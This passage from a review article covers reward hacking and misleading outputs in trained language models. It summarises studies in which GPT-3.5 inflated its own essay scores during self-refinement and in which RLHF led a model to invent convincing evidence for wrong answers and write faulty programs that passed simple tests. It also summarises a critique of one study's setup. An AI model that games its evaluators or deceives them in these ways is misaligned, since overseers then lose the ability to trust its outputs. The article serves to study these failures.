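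A whole biography has no single answer to match. A developer would have to turn it into separate questions, as FactTune-MC does, and also compare the judge's answers with the biography's claims. Zhou leaves such open-ended answers to future work.

### Inflated scores without training

A model can exploit its own judgement even when its parameters do not change. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 revise 23 college application essays five times. In each round, one copy of the model scored the essay and suggested improvements, and another rewrote it. Three people independently graded every version using the same written criteria.

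The scores GPT-3.5 gave rose and then levelled off, while the human scores fell in the last round. People agreed that grammar and punctuation kept improving, but their scores for depth, detail and style soon levelled off or fell. GPT-4's scores were also too high, but they diverged less from the human scores, which recovered in later rounds.

Shared history seems to have caused much of the inflation. A fresh copy of GPT-3.5 that saw only one version of the essay gave scores close to the human ones. The gap between the working judge's scores and the human scores also became statistically insignificant when the writer and judge saw different numbers of earlier versions. Pan and colleagues suggest that a shared conversation leads both copies to misread the criteria in the same way.

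This is another reason to judge each answer in a new conversation. Doing so would not have prevented the inflation in Zhou's experiment, because the judge already saw each answer separately and training still changed the policy so that its wrong answers looked convincing.

### People also approve wrong answers

Human judges can make the same kind of mistake. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024; not the group that developed RLFH) measured how often people accepted a model's wrong answers before and after RLHF. In one task, 35 people had three minutes to decide whether the model had correctly answered a question about a long story, which they could consult. In the other, ten students had ten minutes to test a program. The researchers compared false-positive rates on problems the model got wrong both before and after training.

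| Task | Training reward | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | Wrong answers accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a story | Reward model trained for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions about a story | Reward model trained on general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | Passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

People approved more of the model's answers after training, although accuracy barely improved. The trained model invented more convincing evidence for its wrong answers, and its faulty programs passed the simple tests that people wrote.

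The setup may explain much of this increase. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report serious flaws in the experiment's code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. During training, the policy received only the first 482 tokens of stories that averaged about 5,000, so it often lacked the information needed to answer, and the reward models received none of the story. When they gave the full story to both the policy and the reward model and switched to a newer model, accuracy rose along with the reward. They corrected only the version with the general reward model and did not repeat the human ratings. Wen and colleagues replied that withholding the story from the reward model was realistic, because people checking answers often lack time to read long documents.

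The dispute mainly concerns how much RLHF increases the problem. Even before RLHF, people who had the story in front of them and a bonus for correct decisions accepted more than 40% of the wrong answers. The tasks differ, so this rate can't be compared directly with those of Zhou's judges, but it shows that a policy could also exploit hurried human judgements used as a reward. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for actual correctness, it became more accurate, and its remaining errors misled people far less often.
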